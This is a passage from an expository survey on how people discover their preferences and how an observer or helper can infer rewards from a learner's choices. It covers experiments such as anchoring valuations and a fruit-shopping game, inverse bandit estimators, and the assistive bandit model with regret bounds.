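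Cyert and DeGroot thought their theory could also account for fads, since people may drop a product when they revise their opinion of how much they like it. Houlding thinks it more likely that tastes themselves change. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, which is that someone stops buying a product they used to buy. But the two explanations call for different kinds of help, because what a person found out about their tastes five years ago is still good evidence if tastes are fixed but may be out of date if they drift.

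### Are tastes discovered or made up?

Adaptive utility assumes that people have tastes to discover. The economist Charles Plott made a similar claim, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people may not know their preferences at first, but experience and feedback bring their choices closer to those preferences.

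Some experiments fit this well. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) points to work on the Allais paradox, an inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Repeating the choices reduced the inconsistency only when people saw the outcome each time. People also tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, and in several experiments this gap narrowed as they gained experience. How much there is to discover probably depends on the choice. People predict fairly well how much they will enjoy familiar things in the near future, but are worse at predicting how their own tastes will change.

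Many psychologists doubt that there is a settled preference to discover. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who edited *The Construction of Preference*, are associated with the view that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for one, so the answer depends on how the question is put. The best-known evidence is the social security number experiment mentioned earlier, which Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* describes how they offered business students products worth between $10 and $100, including wine, chocolates, books and computer equipment. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay for it.

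Those with numbers in the lowest fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth at $27.91. Since the digits are essentially random, the two groups should have liked wine about equally. Yet each person gave higher prices to things that were noticeably better or larger. An economist who saw only these later valuations would find an orderly demand curve and might take it for evidence of stable preferences. Ariely and colleagues also report that experience with a good did not weaken the effect, which directly challenges Plott.

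The students may have known which bottle of wine they preferred without knowing how to express this in dollars, so the prices don't show that they had no tastes. A helper could still rely on their comparisons to choose which bottle to bring, but not to decide whether the pleasure of a better bottle is worth $15, because the digits changed how much the students were willing to pay for wine.

More consistent choices don't settle the dispute either. In experiments Kingsley and Brown reported in 2010, people became more consistent as they worked through a long series of paired comparisons, and the error term in a random utility model fitted to their answers shrank. Kingsley and Brown read this as preference learning. But Spicer and colleagues' subjects also became more consistent over four rounds of the same gambles, mainly by relying on simple rules, and Ariely and colleagues' students were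 consistent around an arbitrary starting point. A better test would be to give people different anchors, let them use the product for a while, and check whether their valuations converge.

### How much do people discover?

Delaney and colleagues assumed that people discover their tastes and asked how complete that discovery would be. In 2018 they paid 646 people to play an online shopping game with bread and ten imaginary fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, but the player at first saw only a guess. The guess differed from the true value by a random error of up to 25 points either way for some players and up to 49 for others. Players could buy three items per round in some versions and six in others, and the game lasted 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was available in about a quarter or half of the rounds.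 Once a player bought a fruit, its true value replaced the guess. The game is therefore like a bandit in which a single pull reveals an arm's value, but some arms are unavailable in any given round.

By round 20, players had tried about 87% of the goods, and three-quarters of players had bought nothing new in the last five rounds. Only 58% had tried every fruit that was worth more than bread, and in the 10-round game only 26% had. They lost little by this, earning 95% of the points available in the final round of the longer game and 91% in the final round of the shorter one. But the values lay in a narrow range and trying a fruit took one unit, so we can't infer much from this about what people lose by never trying a different job or city.

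In the long game, a third of the players had tried every fruit whose guess was above 65 and had still missed at least one that was worth more than bread. Their beliefs about the fruits' likely values gave them no reason to keep looking, although the information might still have been worth having. The share falls to 12% under a stricter test, which counts only players who had also tried the fruits that would have been worth buying for information.

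Their beliefs had also become too pessimistic. Players' guesses were right on average at the start, but by round 20 they underestimated each fruit they had never tried by about 15 points. People tend to buy a fruit they overestimate and discover their mistake, but they leave alone a fruit they underestimate, so they never correct that mistake. The same thing happens to the greedy learner who had one bad day by the window.

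In their later paper, *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) conclude that people's choices eventually become stable but may not match their true preferences. They expect impatient, cautious or poor people to learn less about what they like, and they expect less learning about goods that are rare, expensive or available only in large quantities. So an observer may learn more from a stable choice about what the person was able to try than about what they would like.

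The fruit game can't show whether Plott or the psychologists are right, because the experimenters supplied the tastes. It shows what follows if people have fixed preferences and learn them from a single try. Players also made plain mistakes. In 21% of all choices, they bought a good they had already tried when they knew another available good was worth more, though usually only a little more, so some of their reversals had nothing to do with learning. Reversals became less common after the fifth round. Even so, Delaney and colleagues' regression implies that, among players with the smaller budget and the more accurate guesses, about 30% in the short game and 21% in the long one made a final-round choice that contradicted an earlier one.

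The players also didn't plan ahead as the Bayesian with three days left would. Someone with 20 rounds left has more to gain from experimenting early than someone with 10, yet players in the long game tried fewer new fruits in the first round than those in the short game. The long-game players then caught up and learned faster over the rest of the first ten rounds. Delaney and colleagues have no explanation for the slow start.

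Other researchers have compared people's play in laboratory bandits with particular strategies. In 2014, Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard proposed a strategy that resembles the upper-confidence-bound strategies but starts from prior beliefs about the arms. They found that a version with some randomness in its choices described people's play well after they fitted its parameters. Good prior beliefs, including beliefs about which arms are alike, can greatly improve results in short games, but they also make choices harder to interpret. Someone who sits by the window for the first week may be acting on years of experience in other offices or testing a place they know nothing about.

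### What experimenting reveals

An observer can use the difference between trying something and wanting it. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, imagines a commuter, Alice, in a city where the ride-hailing company Uber has just arrived. To add numbers to the example, suppose the bus is worth 0.6 to her and she thinks Uber is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.9. Uber's expected value is then 0.55, so if she starts a new job tomorrow and will walk there, she takes the bus today.

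If she will face the same choice tomorrow, an Uber ride today has another use. She will take Uber again if it turns out to be worth 0.9, and otherwise go back to the bus, which gives her 0.75 on average tomorrow instead of 0.6. She tries Uber as long as tomorrow counts for more than a third as much as today. In general, if she consumes $c$ today and chooses from menu $A$ tomorrow, the value of the plan in Cooke's model is

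$$W(c, A) = \mathbb{E}[u(c)] + \delta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}[u(a)\,|\,u(c)]\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on tomorrow. The inner expectation is what Alice will think of option $a$ once she knows how much she liked $c$. If she thinks that ride-hailing services are much alike, a trip with Uber's rival Lyft can teach her about Uber too.

Cooke says that someone is experimenting if they choose one option today whenever tomorrow's option is already fixed, whatever it is, but a different one when they can choose again tomorrow. In his model, anyone who experiments with the bus and Uber must think that either could turn out to be better. Someone who doesn't experiment may be just as unsure but think the trial isn't worth it.

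To measure Alice's uncertainty, the observer can replace the bus with a sure thing of adjustable value, such as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes with known odds. If $\delta$ is 1, she experiments with Uber when the sure thing is worth between 0.55 and about 0.67. The bottom of that range is always the expected value of the uncertain option. Cooke also shows how to recover the rest of her beliefs. Suppose she will ride with Uber today, and the observer can find out how much she values the right to choose tomorrow between Uber and a sure thing worth $\beta$. That right is worth 0.55 to her when $\beta$ is below 0.2, because she will choose Uber whatever she learns. Between 0.2 and 0.9, its value rises by half a unit for each unit of $\beta$, because there is an even chance that she will want the sure thing. Above 0.9, its value equals $\beta$. The slope at each value of $\beta$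 is the probability she gives to Uber being worth $\beta$ or less to her.

These are beliefs about her tastes, and the observer still doesn't know whether Uber is worth 0.2 or 0.9 to her. The observer learns more from what she does after the trial. If she goes back to the bus, Uber disappointed her. Her second choice is better evidence of her taste than her first, although counting rides would weight them equally.

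People seldom reveal how much they would pay for tomorrow's options. Cooke's more practical example is a doctor with two depressed patients with identical symptoms, one of whom will come back regularly while the other probably won't. If the doctor prescribes them different antidepressants, we may infer that the first patient's prescription is partly a test. The model also makes the strong assumptions that one try reveals exactly how much Alice likes something, that she can't learn by thinking it over, and that she has only two periods. Piermont, Takeoka and Teper, in work that Cooke discusses, allow an endless series of choices and assume less about each one. A person learns only which of two options they prefer, after trying both. The observer can then infer which discoveries the person thinks might follow from earlier ones.

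### Learning about detergent

Shopping records contain no menus for tomorrow and no gambles with known odds, so economists who use them have to assume a form for the learning and estimate it. According to Houlding, Erdem and Keane did this in 1996 using three years of liquid detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. In their model, shoppers are unsure how good each brand is, especially a new one, and learn from using it and from advertisements. One wash is weak evidence, because it may take months to find out whether a detergent fades colours or removes a particular stain.

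The standard way to model this is with normal distributions. Suppose a household's belief about a brand's quality has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and each use gives a signal equal to the true quality plus noise with variance $s$. After $n$ uses with an average signal of $\bar{x}$, the household's estimate is

$$\frac{s}{nv + s}\, m + \frac{nv}{nv + s}\, \bar{x}.$$

If the noise variance is four times the variance of the initial belief, experience has a weight of 20% after one use, 50% after four and 80% after 16. The analyst doesn't see the signals, but can work out how likely a household's purchases would be for any given series of signals and average over the series that might have occurred. This requires an assumption about how people learn. If many households buy a new brand once and few return, its estimated quality will tend to be lower than those households expected.

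Erdem and Keane compared two models of detergent shoppers. In the first, shoppers take the brand that seems best now. In the second, they also consider what they will learn for later purchases. The second model fitted slightly better, which is some evidence that people try detergents partly for information, but the difference is too small to show much about how far ahead they look.

### Habit

A household that buys the same detergent for three years may have tried the others and found the best, or it may be buying out of habit. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (Sadhukhan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model of repeated choice without rewards or beliefs. It adapts a model of ants, which leave a scent that attracts other ants to the path they took. With two options, the chance that a person picks the first one next time is $h(R)$, where $R$ is the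 first option's share of that person's past choices and $h$ is any function that never decreases. The model can also give some past choices more weight than others.

They fitted this to film ratings from the website MovieLens, treating each rated film as a choice between two genres. For comedy and romance, they had 76,094 users and used each person's 11th to 15th choices to predict the 16th to 20th.

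| Share of comedies among past choices | Estimated chance that the next choice is a comedy |
|---|---|
| 16% | 24% |
| 33% | 47% |
| 49% | 58% |
| 67% | 69% |
| 83% | 77% |

The predictions were accurate, and Sadhukhan and colleagues take frequent past choices as a sign of stronger preference. But the same pattern would appear if past choices had no influence. Suppose half of all viewers pick a comedy 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, whatever they have watched before. Among people whose last film was a comedy, 68% will pick a comedy next, compared with 32% of those whose last film was a romance. The last film is only evidence of which kind of viewer someone is. Sadhukhan and colleagues assume that all users follow the same rule, so their model treats any such differences between people as effects of their past choices.

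Ratings should help distinguish habit from learning. People who are learning what they like should return to a genre because they enjoyed it, whereas habit depends only on how often they chose it. Sadhukhan and colleagues weighted each past choice by its rating, but this didn't improve the predictions for any of the four pairs of genres they tried. This is only weak evidence for habit, because in their model a comedy that someone hated still makes them more likely to choose another, though by less than one they loved, whereas someone who was learning would become less likely to choose another.

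Cooke defines experimenting in a way meant to exclude habit. If Alice takes Uber today because using it makes her like it more, she should also take it even if Uber will be her only option tomorrow. Someone who wants information has no reason to, since there will be nothing to decide. This definition identifies people who are trying new things, but people who have stopped are a harder case. Someone who has kept their desk against the wall for a year may have learned that they like it there, given up on the window after one bad day, or stopped thinking about it. The news that they will be in the office for another five years might prompt a learner to give the window another day, but it would not affect someone acting from habit or a learner who is already sure that the wall is better.

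## Inferring rewards by watching someone learn

In the inverse bandit problem, an observer sees which arm a learner pulls in each round, but none of the rewards, and tries to work out how good each arm is. Chan and colleagues posed the problem in 2019 as a step towards helping the learner. The observer can learn about the arms only because the learner's choices respond to rewards. If someone moves their desk after a bad day and leaves it alone after a good one, an observer who knows this can tell what kind of day they had by whether the desk moved.

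### Five days at a desk

Suppose the desk can go only against the wall or by the window, and the observer sees it against the wall for three days, then by the window for two. At the start, the observer considers every share of good days from 0 to 100% equally likely for each place.

We first assume that the person is noisily optimal and picks at random on 10% of days, so they sit in the better place 95% of the time. If the wall is better, these five choices are 19 times as likely as they are if the window is better, so the observer is 95% sure that the wall is better. The order of the days makes no difference.

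Now assume the person is a greedy learner who starts out as ignorant as the observer. Each morning they choose the place where they think a good day is more likely, and toss a coin if the places are tied. After $g$ good days out of $n$ in one place, they estimate the probability of a good day there as $(g+1)/(n+2)$, which is 1/2 for a place they haven't tried.

The first day against the wall must have been good. After a bad one, their estimate for the wall would have fallen to 1/3, and they would have tried the window. The second day must have been bad, because two good days would have kept them at the wall even if the third was bad. Both places then stood at 1/2, and they went back to the wall on a coin toss. The third day was bad too, which lowered the wall to 2/5, so they moved to the window. The fourth day must have been good, or they would have gone back to the wall, but we can't tell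 whether the fifth was good or bad.

| | If the person is noisily optimal | If the person is a greedy learner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of good days against the wall | 65% | 40% |
| Estimated share of good days by the window | 35% | 67% |
| Probability that the window is better | 5% | 80% |

The two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions from the same five choices. For the greedy learner, the order matters a great deal, and two window days followed by three wall days would have suggested a preference for the wall. But the greedy model would be just as misleading about someone who knew what they liked, so it isn't a safer default.

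### The cost of the wrong model

Chan and colleagues made the same comparison with simulated learners, using four arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and five pulls. For each learner, they computed the observer's beliefs about the arms twice, once with the correct model of the learner and once assuming the learner was noisily optimal. They scored each set of beliefs by the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the arms' true average rewards. An observer who ignores the choices and keeps the uniform prior scores 0, so a negative score means that learning from the choices left the observer with worse beliefs than the prior.

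In the desk example, suppose that 80% of window days and 60% of wall days are actually good. The greedy model then assigns these true rates a density of 1.84, for a score of 0.61 (using natural logarithms). The noisily optimal model assigns them a density of 0.1, for a score of −2.3. Chan and colleagues' scores were as follows.

| How the person chooses | Score with the right model | Score assuming noisily optimal choice |
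|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit (a noisy relative of UCB, used as a model of people) | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The right model gives better inferences than the wrong one for all five learners, and for three of them the wrong model is worse than not watching at all. But even with the right model, the observer learns almost nothing from five pulls by a learner using Thompson sampling or the upper-credible-limit strategy, because both choose so randomly in the early rounds. The Gittins index and win-stay-lose-shift tie each choice closely to the rewards so far, so the observer can infer the rewards from the choices.

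Chan and colleagues computed the scores by random sampling, and the differences between the columns are more trustworthy than the exact values. For example, the score of 1.55 is too high if the logarithms are natural, because knowing for certain which of four arms is best would score only ln 4, or about 1.39.

### Why exploration shows the size of a gap

Someone who always pulls the best arm reveals nothing about how much worse the others are, but someone who is still learning reveals more. If a learner gives up on the middle of the room after a few days but keeps returning to the wall for months, the middle is probably much worse than the window and the wall only slightly worse.

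Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, proved guarantees based on this intuition. Their observer sees one sequence of pulls, has no prior beliefs, and tries to estimate every arm's average reward numerically. They assume the observer knows the best arm's average, though not which arm it is. Without this assumption, the observer could recover at most the differences between the arms' averages, because adding the same amount to every reward needn't change a learner's behaviour.

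They began with a limit on what any observer can achieve, whatever strategy the learner uses. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages between 1/4 and 3/4, take any inferior arm $k$. There is a second set of arms, differing only in arm $k$'s average, such that every method of estimation has an expected error on at least one of the two sets of

$$\frac{1}{16}\,\min\left\{\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]}},\; 1\right\}$$

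or more, where $\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]$ is the expected number of times the learner pulls arm $k$ in the original set. The proof shifts arm $k$'s average by about 0.3 divided by the square root of that number. As in Lai and Robbins's proof, only pulls of arm $k$ can tell the two cases apart, and with so few of them the learner's choices are nearly the same in both. The limit applies even to an observer who sees every reward.

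For an arm with 100 pulls the limit is only 0.006, which is not a serious obstacle, but it shrinks very slowly as the number of rounds $T$ grows. Halving it takes four times as many pulls. A learner whose regret grows logarithmically pulls each inferior arm in proportion to $\ln T$, so quadrupling the pulls means raising $T$ to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 rounds to $10^{16}$.

### Learners who reveal only their favourite

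Exploration helps the observer only if how much the learner explores depends on the rewards. In Guo and colleagues' counterexample, a strategy called explore-then-commit, the learner pulls arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, then settles on whichever has the highest average reward so far. Someone with 1,000 days would move the desk around at random for 100 days and spend the other 900 in one place. This strategy is consistent, but the observer sees the same pattern whether the wall is nearly as good as the window or far worse, and learns only which place had the higher average.

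*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* extends the point to sequential problems with changing states. If the observer knows only that the learner's regret per round goes to zero, no method can guarantee that the observer's reward estimates will improve. The observer can still find good actions by predicting that the learner's last action is the best one. In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's regret from following this rule is at most 1 more than the learner's.

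The same work shows that an observer can recover the rewards from the choices of a learner who follows the logit formula. The learner's estimates converge to the true rewards, so the share of each choice stabilizes, and the observer can calculate the rewards from these shares. The observer must know the scale of the learner's errors and the sum of all the rewards, and the learner must never stop making mistakes. With the logit shares computed earlier for the three desk layouts (69%, 25% and 6%), the person would keep losing about 0.08 good days per day indefinitely.

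A low-regret learner doesn't do that, but the observer could estimate an inferior arm's gap, $\Delta$, from how many times the learner pulls it, which for many good strategies is roughly $\ln T/\Delta^2$. However, the count also includes a constant factor that differs from arm to arm, and the resulting error doesn't shrink with time.

For example, a learner who matches Lai and Robbins's formula over 10,000 days spends about 88 of them against the wall and 16 in the middle. If the observer knows that the wall's gap is 0.2 and uses this to set the constant, they estimate the middle's gap as $0.2 \times \sqrt{88/16} \approx 0.47$. The true gap is 0.5, and the estimate would still be 0.47 after a million days.

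### The moment a learner gives up

Guo and colleagues get round this by using the timing of the pulls, for learners whose strategy the observer knows. The easiest to read is successive elimination. This learner pulls every remaining arm once per cycle, and drops an arm when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. After $n$ cycles, "too far" means at least

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}.$$

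This threshold falls as evidence accumulates. In the last cycle before the learner drops an arm, the gap in average rewards is just under the threshold, and one cycle later it is just over. The observer can therefore use the threshold as an estimate of the gap, and needs to know only when the learner last pulled the arm.

With 10,000 days ahead of them, a person who follows this strategy would typically drop the middle of the room after about 295 days there and the wall after about 1,842. From these counts, the formula gives a gap of 0.2 for the wall and 0.5 for the middle. Chance variation in the rewards would typically make these estimates wrong by about 0.015 and 0.035, respectively. Someone who had seen all the rewards up to that point would estimate the gaps no more accurately. But the strategy that allows this precision loses the learner about 516 good days, where Lai and Robbins's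 formula gives 25.5.

A UCB learner never drops an arm for good, so the observer has to look at a switch between arms instead. In Guo and colleagues' version, an arm pulled $n_k$ times so far gets a bonus of $\sqrt{2 \ln T / n_k}$. When the learner moves the desk to the wall and then back to the window, the two arms' scores must be almost equal. The difference between their average rewards is therefore close to the difference between their bonuses, which the observer can calculate from the pull counts. Guo and colleagues use the last such switch. If the desk has by then spent 310 days against the wall and 9,600 by the window, the bonuses are 0.244 and 0.044, and the estimated gap is 0.2.

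They proved that for both strategies the expected error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\left(\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]\sqrt{K}\right)}{\mathbb{E}[N_k(T)]}},$$

which is within a logarithmic factor of the lower limit. The proof needs a long sequence. For our three layouts the guarantee starts at about 18,200 rounds, or fifty years of placing a desk every day. The estimates may be useful sooner than that, but nothing in the theorem says so.

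With two arms, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/R(T)}$, again ignoring logarithms, so the rewards are easier to estimate when the learner has higher regret. Guo and colleagues checked this in simulations of 500 to 5,000 rounds, where they made some learners explore more than necessary. The squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to regret. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate because the learners soon stopped pulling them.

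They also ran a UCB learner on battery-charging data, with battery lifetime as the reward. The observer could estimate the lifetimes under 20 charging methods from the order of the tests alone, and the estimates improved as the sequence grew longer. This is a reasonable test of the method, though anyone who had run those experiments would presumably already have the results.

For batteries it is also reasonable to assume that the observer knows the algorithm, but people don't follow a specified one. If the observer knows the type of strategy but not the size of the learner's thresholds or bonuses, the method still recovers the gaps up to a common scale, so the observer could tell that the middle's gap is two and a half times the wall's. But both estimators require a learner who follows fixed rules without randomness. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem, and note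 that people are known to randomise.

### Recovering what the learner believes

These estimators measure the gap between the average rewards the learner has experienced from the arms. This is close to the true gap only because the learner has tried each arm many times. After a week at a desk, the experienced gap and the true gap may be far apart, and the observer has to decide which to estimate.

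In related work, Jacq and colleagues proposed a setting in 2019 called learning from a learner, which looks at how the learner changes. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes it, the observer sees a series of policies, with examples of behaviour under each, and looks for a reward that explains every step from one policy to the next. The observer uses the direction of improvement as evidence, so the learner never has to become an expert. But this requires many examples of each policy, and a person at a desk provides only one choice a day.

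In 2022, Hüyük and colleagues studied inverse contextual bandits. In these problems, the best choice depends on circumstances such as a patient's condition, and the observer tries to trace how a decision-maker's knowledge changed over time. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) calls the 2022 study the only work to address the inverse bandit problem directly, overlooking work by Chan and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues.

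Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, aim for the beliefs themselves. Their learner randomises in a way that approximates Thompson sampling. For each arm $a$ the learner has a belief about its average reward, with mean $m_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and pulls it with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{m_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $v$ is a fixed increasing function, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm gets more pulls if the learner thinks well of it. An arm whose mean is below $\kappa$ also gets more pulls if the learner is unsure about it.

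The observer can run this formula backwards. With normally distributed beliefs and rewards, $\sigma_a$ depends on how often the learner has pulled each arm and not on what the rewards were, so the observer can calculate it. The unknown $\kappa$ cancels when we compare two arms, which leaves

$$m_b - m_a = \sigma_b\, v^{-1}(q_b) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a).$$

Suppose each day at the desk gets a score, and scores within each place have a standard deviation of 1. The learner's uncertainty about each place also starts at 1 and falls to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ after $n$ days there. After eight days against the wall and three by the window, the uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. If the learner then chooses the wall with probability 70%, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, they believe the wall is better by $0.524 \times (1/3 + 1/2) \approx 0.44$. If they still chose it with probability 70% after 99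 days in each place, the believed gap would be only 0.10. A logit model with a fixed scale would give the same gap in both cases.

The recovered gap may be quite wrong about the desk. A person who had bad luck by the window believes the wall is better, and this method will correctly recover that belief. That belief explains what they are doing now, but a helper would still need to know whether more days by the window would change their mind.

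Exact recovery depends on three assumptions: the learner follows the formula exactly, the observer knows the choice probabilities in every round, and the observer knows the learner's initial uncertainty and the variability of the rewards. Petriconi and colleagues relax each assumption in turn.

The choice probabilities are the hardest to estimate, because an observer can't tell from a single choice how likely it was. If the learner updates only occasionally, the observer can count choices between updates. With four arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 500, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within about 0.094 of its true value, but few people would make 500 choices before reconsidering. They also tried using the previous 20, 50 or 100 choices of a learner who updates all the time, but they offer no guarantee for this, since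 the probabilities change while the observer is counting.

Small errors in the estimated probabilities matter little while the learner is undecided, but they matter more when the learner almost always makes the same choice. For the person with 99 days in each place, if the observer estimates the probability of choosing the wall at 50.9% when it is really 50%, the estimate of the believed gap is off by less than 0.005. If the observer estimates 99.9% when the true probability is 99%, the estimated gap is 0.62 instead of 0.47. If the person chooses the wall on every day of a batch, the estimated gap is infinite.

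For this reason, Petriconi and colleagues try to recover rewards only in rounds where the learner pulls an arm other than their overall favourite, and where that arm and the favourite each have a reasonable probability of being pulled (at least 40% in their main tests of different learners). These rounds become rare as the learner settles, and with eight arms there were very few to begin with.

They ran 100 simulations for each setting. When the learner followed the formula and the observer knew the probabilities, recovery was exact apart from rounding. They then tried three other randomised strategies over 2,000 rounds, including true Thompson sampling, again with known probabilities. With two or four arms, Thompson sampling gave the smallest errors of the three. The average error over all rounds fell over time, but this doesn't show better recovery, because rounds without an estimate count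 as zero error. In the rounds they did use, the error levelled off once the learner had mostly settled.

Another simulation tested an observer who was wrong about the learner's initial uncertainty, by a factor of up to four in the variance for one arm. The errors were largest in the early rounds and generally shrank as the learner gained experience. This is a problem when watching a real person, whose prior beliefs are hard to know, because their early choices carry the most information about the gaps and are also the ones the observer is most likely to misread. Prior beliefs matter less later, but by then someone who thinks the wall is slightly better and someone who thinks it is far better may both put the desk there every day.

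## The assistive bandit: rules and conditions for success

An observer who works out what a learner believes but keeps quiet doesn't help the learner. In the assistive bandit, Chan and colleagues let the observer act as a helper. The learner now only suggests which arm to pull, and the helper decides. The helper still never sees the reward.

### One round

Each round $t$ has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, $h_t$.
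2. The helper sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, $a_t$, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the helper pulled and receives its reward, $r_t$. The helper doesn't see the reward.

The person bases each suggestion on the earlier pulls and rewards, $a_1, r_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}$, as a player in an ordinary bandit would. The helper bases each pull on its earlier pulls and every suggestion so far, $h_1, a_1, \dots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t$. Regret is defined as before and depends only on the arms the helper pulls, so a bad suggestion adds no regret if the helper overrules it.

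Suppose a person is a greedy learner and knows nothing about either place for their desk. On Monday they suggest the window, but the helper puts the desk against the wall. On Tuesday they suggest the window again. They would have suggested the wall if Monday had gone well, so a helper who knows how they learn can tell that it went badly. But neither of them has learned anything about the window. The helper's choice determines what the person can learn from the day, and the person's next suggestion is the helper's only evidence of how the day went.

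The model leaves out some things that would matter in an office. The person follows a fixed rule for making suggestions, never stops making them, and doesn't mind if the helper overrules them. Their tastes also stay the same, so any change in their suggestions comes from learning or chance.

A helper can always copy the person's suggestions, and then the pair does exactly as well as the person would alone. Doing better without seeing any rewards is harder.

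### How it differs from related problems

The table compares the assistive bandit with four problems from earlier sections. Inverse optimal control here means inferring the rewards from the choices of someone who already knows the rewards and is noisily optimal.

| Problem | Who acts | Who sees the rewards | Who knows the preferences at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bandit | The player pulls an arm | The player | Nobody |
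| Dueling bandit | The system picks two options and the person picks the winner | Nobody sees a number, but the system sees which option won | The person |
| Inverse optimal control | The person acts and the observer watches | The person | The person |
| Inverse bandit | The person pulls an arm and the observer watches | The person | Nobody |
| Assistive bandit | The person suggests an arm and the helper pulls one | The person | Nobody |

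In both the assistive bandit and the dueling bandit, the system has to increase a total that it can't see. In the version of the dueling bandit that *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) describes, the system receives the average value of the two options it picked but never sees that value. The person who judges a duel already has a view of both options, so the system can learn about an option by asking. In an assistive bandit, the person may not have tried the option yet. If a helper deciding where to put someone's desk asks about a window seat they have never tried, it learns only their guess, and it has to put the desk there to find out more.

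Other versions of the problem change what the person knows or what the assistant sees. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person knows their preference in every round, and the assistant sees the reward after it acts. Both changes make the assistant's job easier.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) lets the helper see what kind of outcome occurred but not how much it was worth to the person. For example, the helper might see that the sun was glaring on the screen without knowing how much this bothered the person. The simulated person is biased against risk, and the helper knows the exact form of the bias and tries to correct for it. In a test with two arms and 300 rounds, where the riskier arm was better on average, the helper raised the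 average total from 82.0 to 84.1. The gain was not statistically significant, and a player without the bias earned 100.4. When the safer arm was better, the bias was an advantage, and the helper reduced the total from 161.4 to 159.2.

### Helping someone who already knows

If the person is noisily optimal, the helper can count the suggestions and pull the arm with the most. Chan and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits what this helper loses. Let $f_i$ be the probability that the person suggests arm $i$ in any round, and $f^*$ the probability that they suggest the best arm. If the suggestions are independent from round to round, and $f^*$ is larger than every other $f_i$, then

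$$R(T) \;\leq\; \sum_{i:\, \mu_i < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

The number of rounds $T$ doesn't appear on the right, so the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

To prove this, note that the helper pulls an inferior arm $i$ only if that arm has at least as many suggestions as the best one. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events is likely to stray from its average, shows that after $t$ rounds the probability of this is at most

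$$e^{-t\left(\sqrt{f^*} - \sqrt{f_i}\right)^2}.$$

This probability shrinks by a constant factor each round, so its sum over all rounds is finite and at most one divided by the squared difference in the exponent. Multiplying this bound by the gap in average rewards and adding up over the inferior arms gives the proposition.

For the three desk layouts, the gaps are 0.2 for the wall and 0.5 for the middle of the room. A noisily optimal person who picks at random on 10% of days suggests the window with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. The squared difference is 0.614 for both, so the limit is

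$$\frac{0.2 + 0.5}{0.614} \approx 1.14.$$

Over any number of days, the pair loses at most 1.14 good days on average. Alone, the person would lose about 233 over 10,000 days, because they never stop making random choices. If the person instead follows the logit formula, with the shares of 69%, 25% and 6% computed earlier, the pair loses at most 3.3 good days on average, and the person alone would lose about 790 over 10,000 days.

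The limit can still be high. If someone suggests the better of two places on only 51% of days, and the gap between them is 0.2, the limit is 1,000 lost good days. The condition that the person suggests the best arm most often is also essential, because taking the most frequent suggestion removes random errors but makes a persistent bias worse. Suppose someone knows that the window is better but suggests the wall on 60% of days out of habit. Alone they lose 0.12 good days per day, but the helper soon puts the desk against the wall every day, and they lose 0.2.

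### Why a learner is harder to help

When the person is learning, no helper can guarantee such a limit on all sets of arms. Chan and colleagues argue that the assistive bandit is at least as hard as a standard bandit, because the helper can't have more information about the rewards than a player who sees them directly.

A single player who sees every reward can act out the roles of both the person and the helper. Before each round, the player works out what the person would suggest given the rewards so far, then pulls the arm the helper would choose in response. This player has the same regret as the pair, so any lower bound on a single player's regret in a standard bandit also applies to the pair.

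Lai and Robbins's logarithmic lower bound therefore also applies to the pair, provided that the pair does well on every set of arms. For the three layouts, the bound's long-run formula gave a loss of 25.5 good days over 10,000 days and kept rising, whereas the total loss with the noisily optimal person never exceeds 1.14.

The informed person escapes this limit because their suggestions distinguish the real world from the second world in Lai and Robbins's proof, where the wall would be slightly better than the window. An informed person suggests the window most often in the real world and the wall most often in the other, so the helper can tell the worlds apart without ever putting the desk against the wall. A learner's suggestions are equally likely in both worlds until someone tries the wall.

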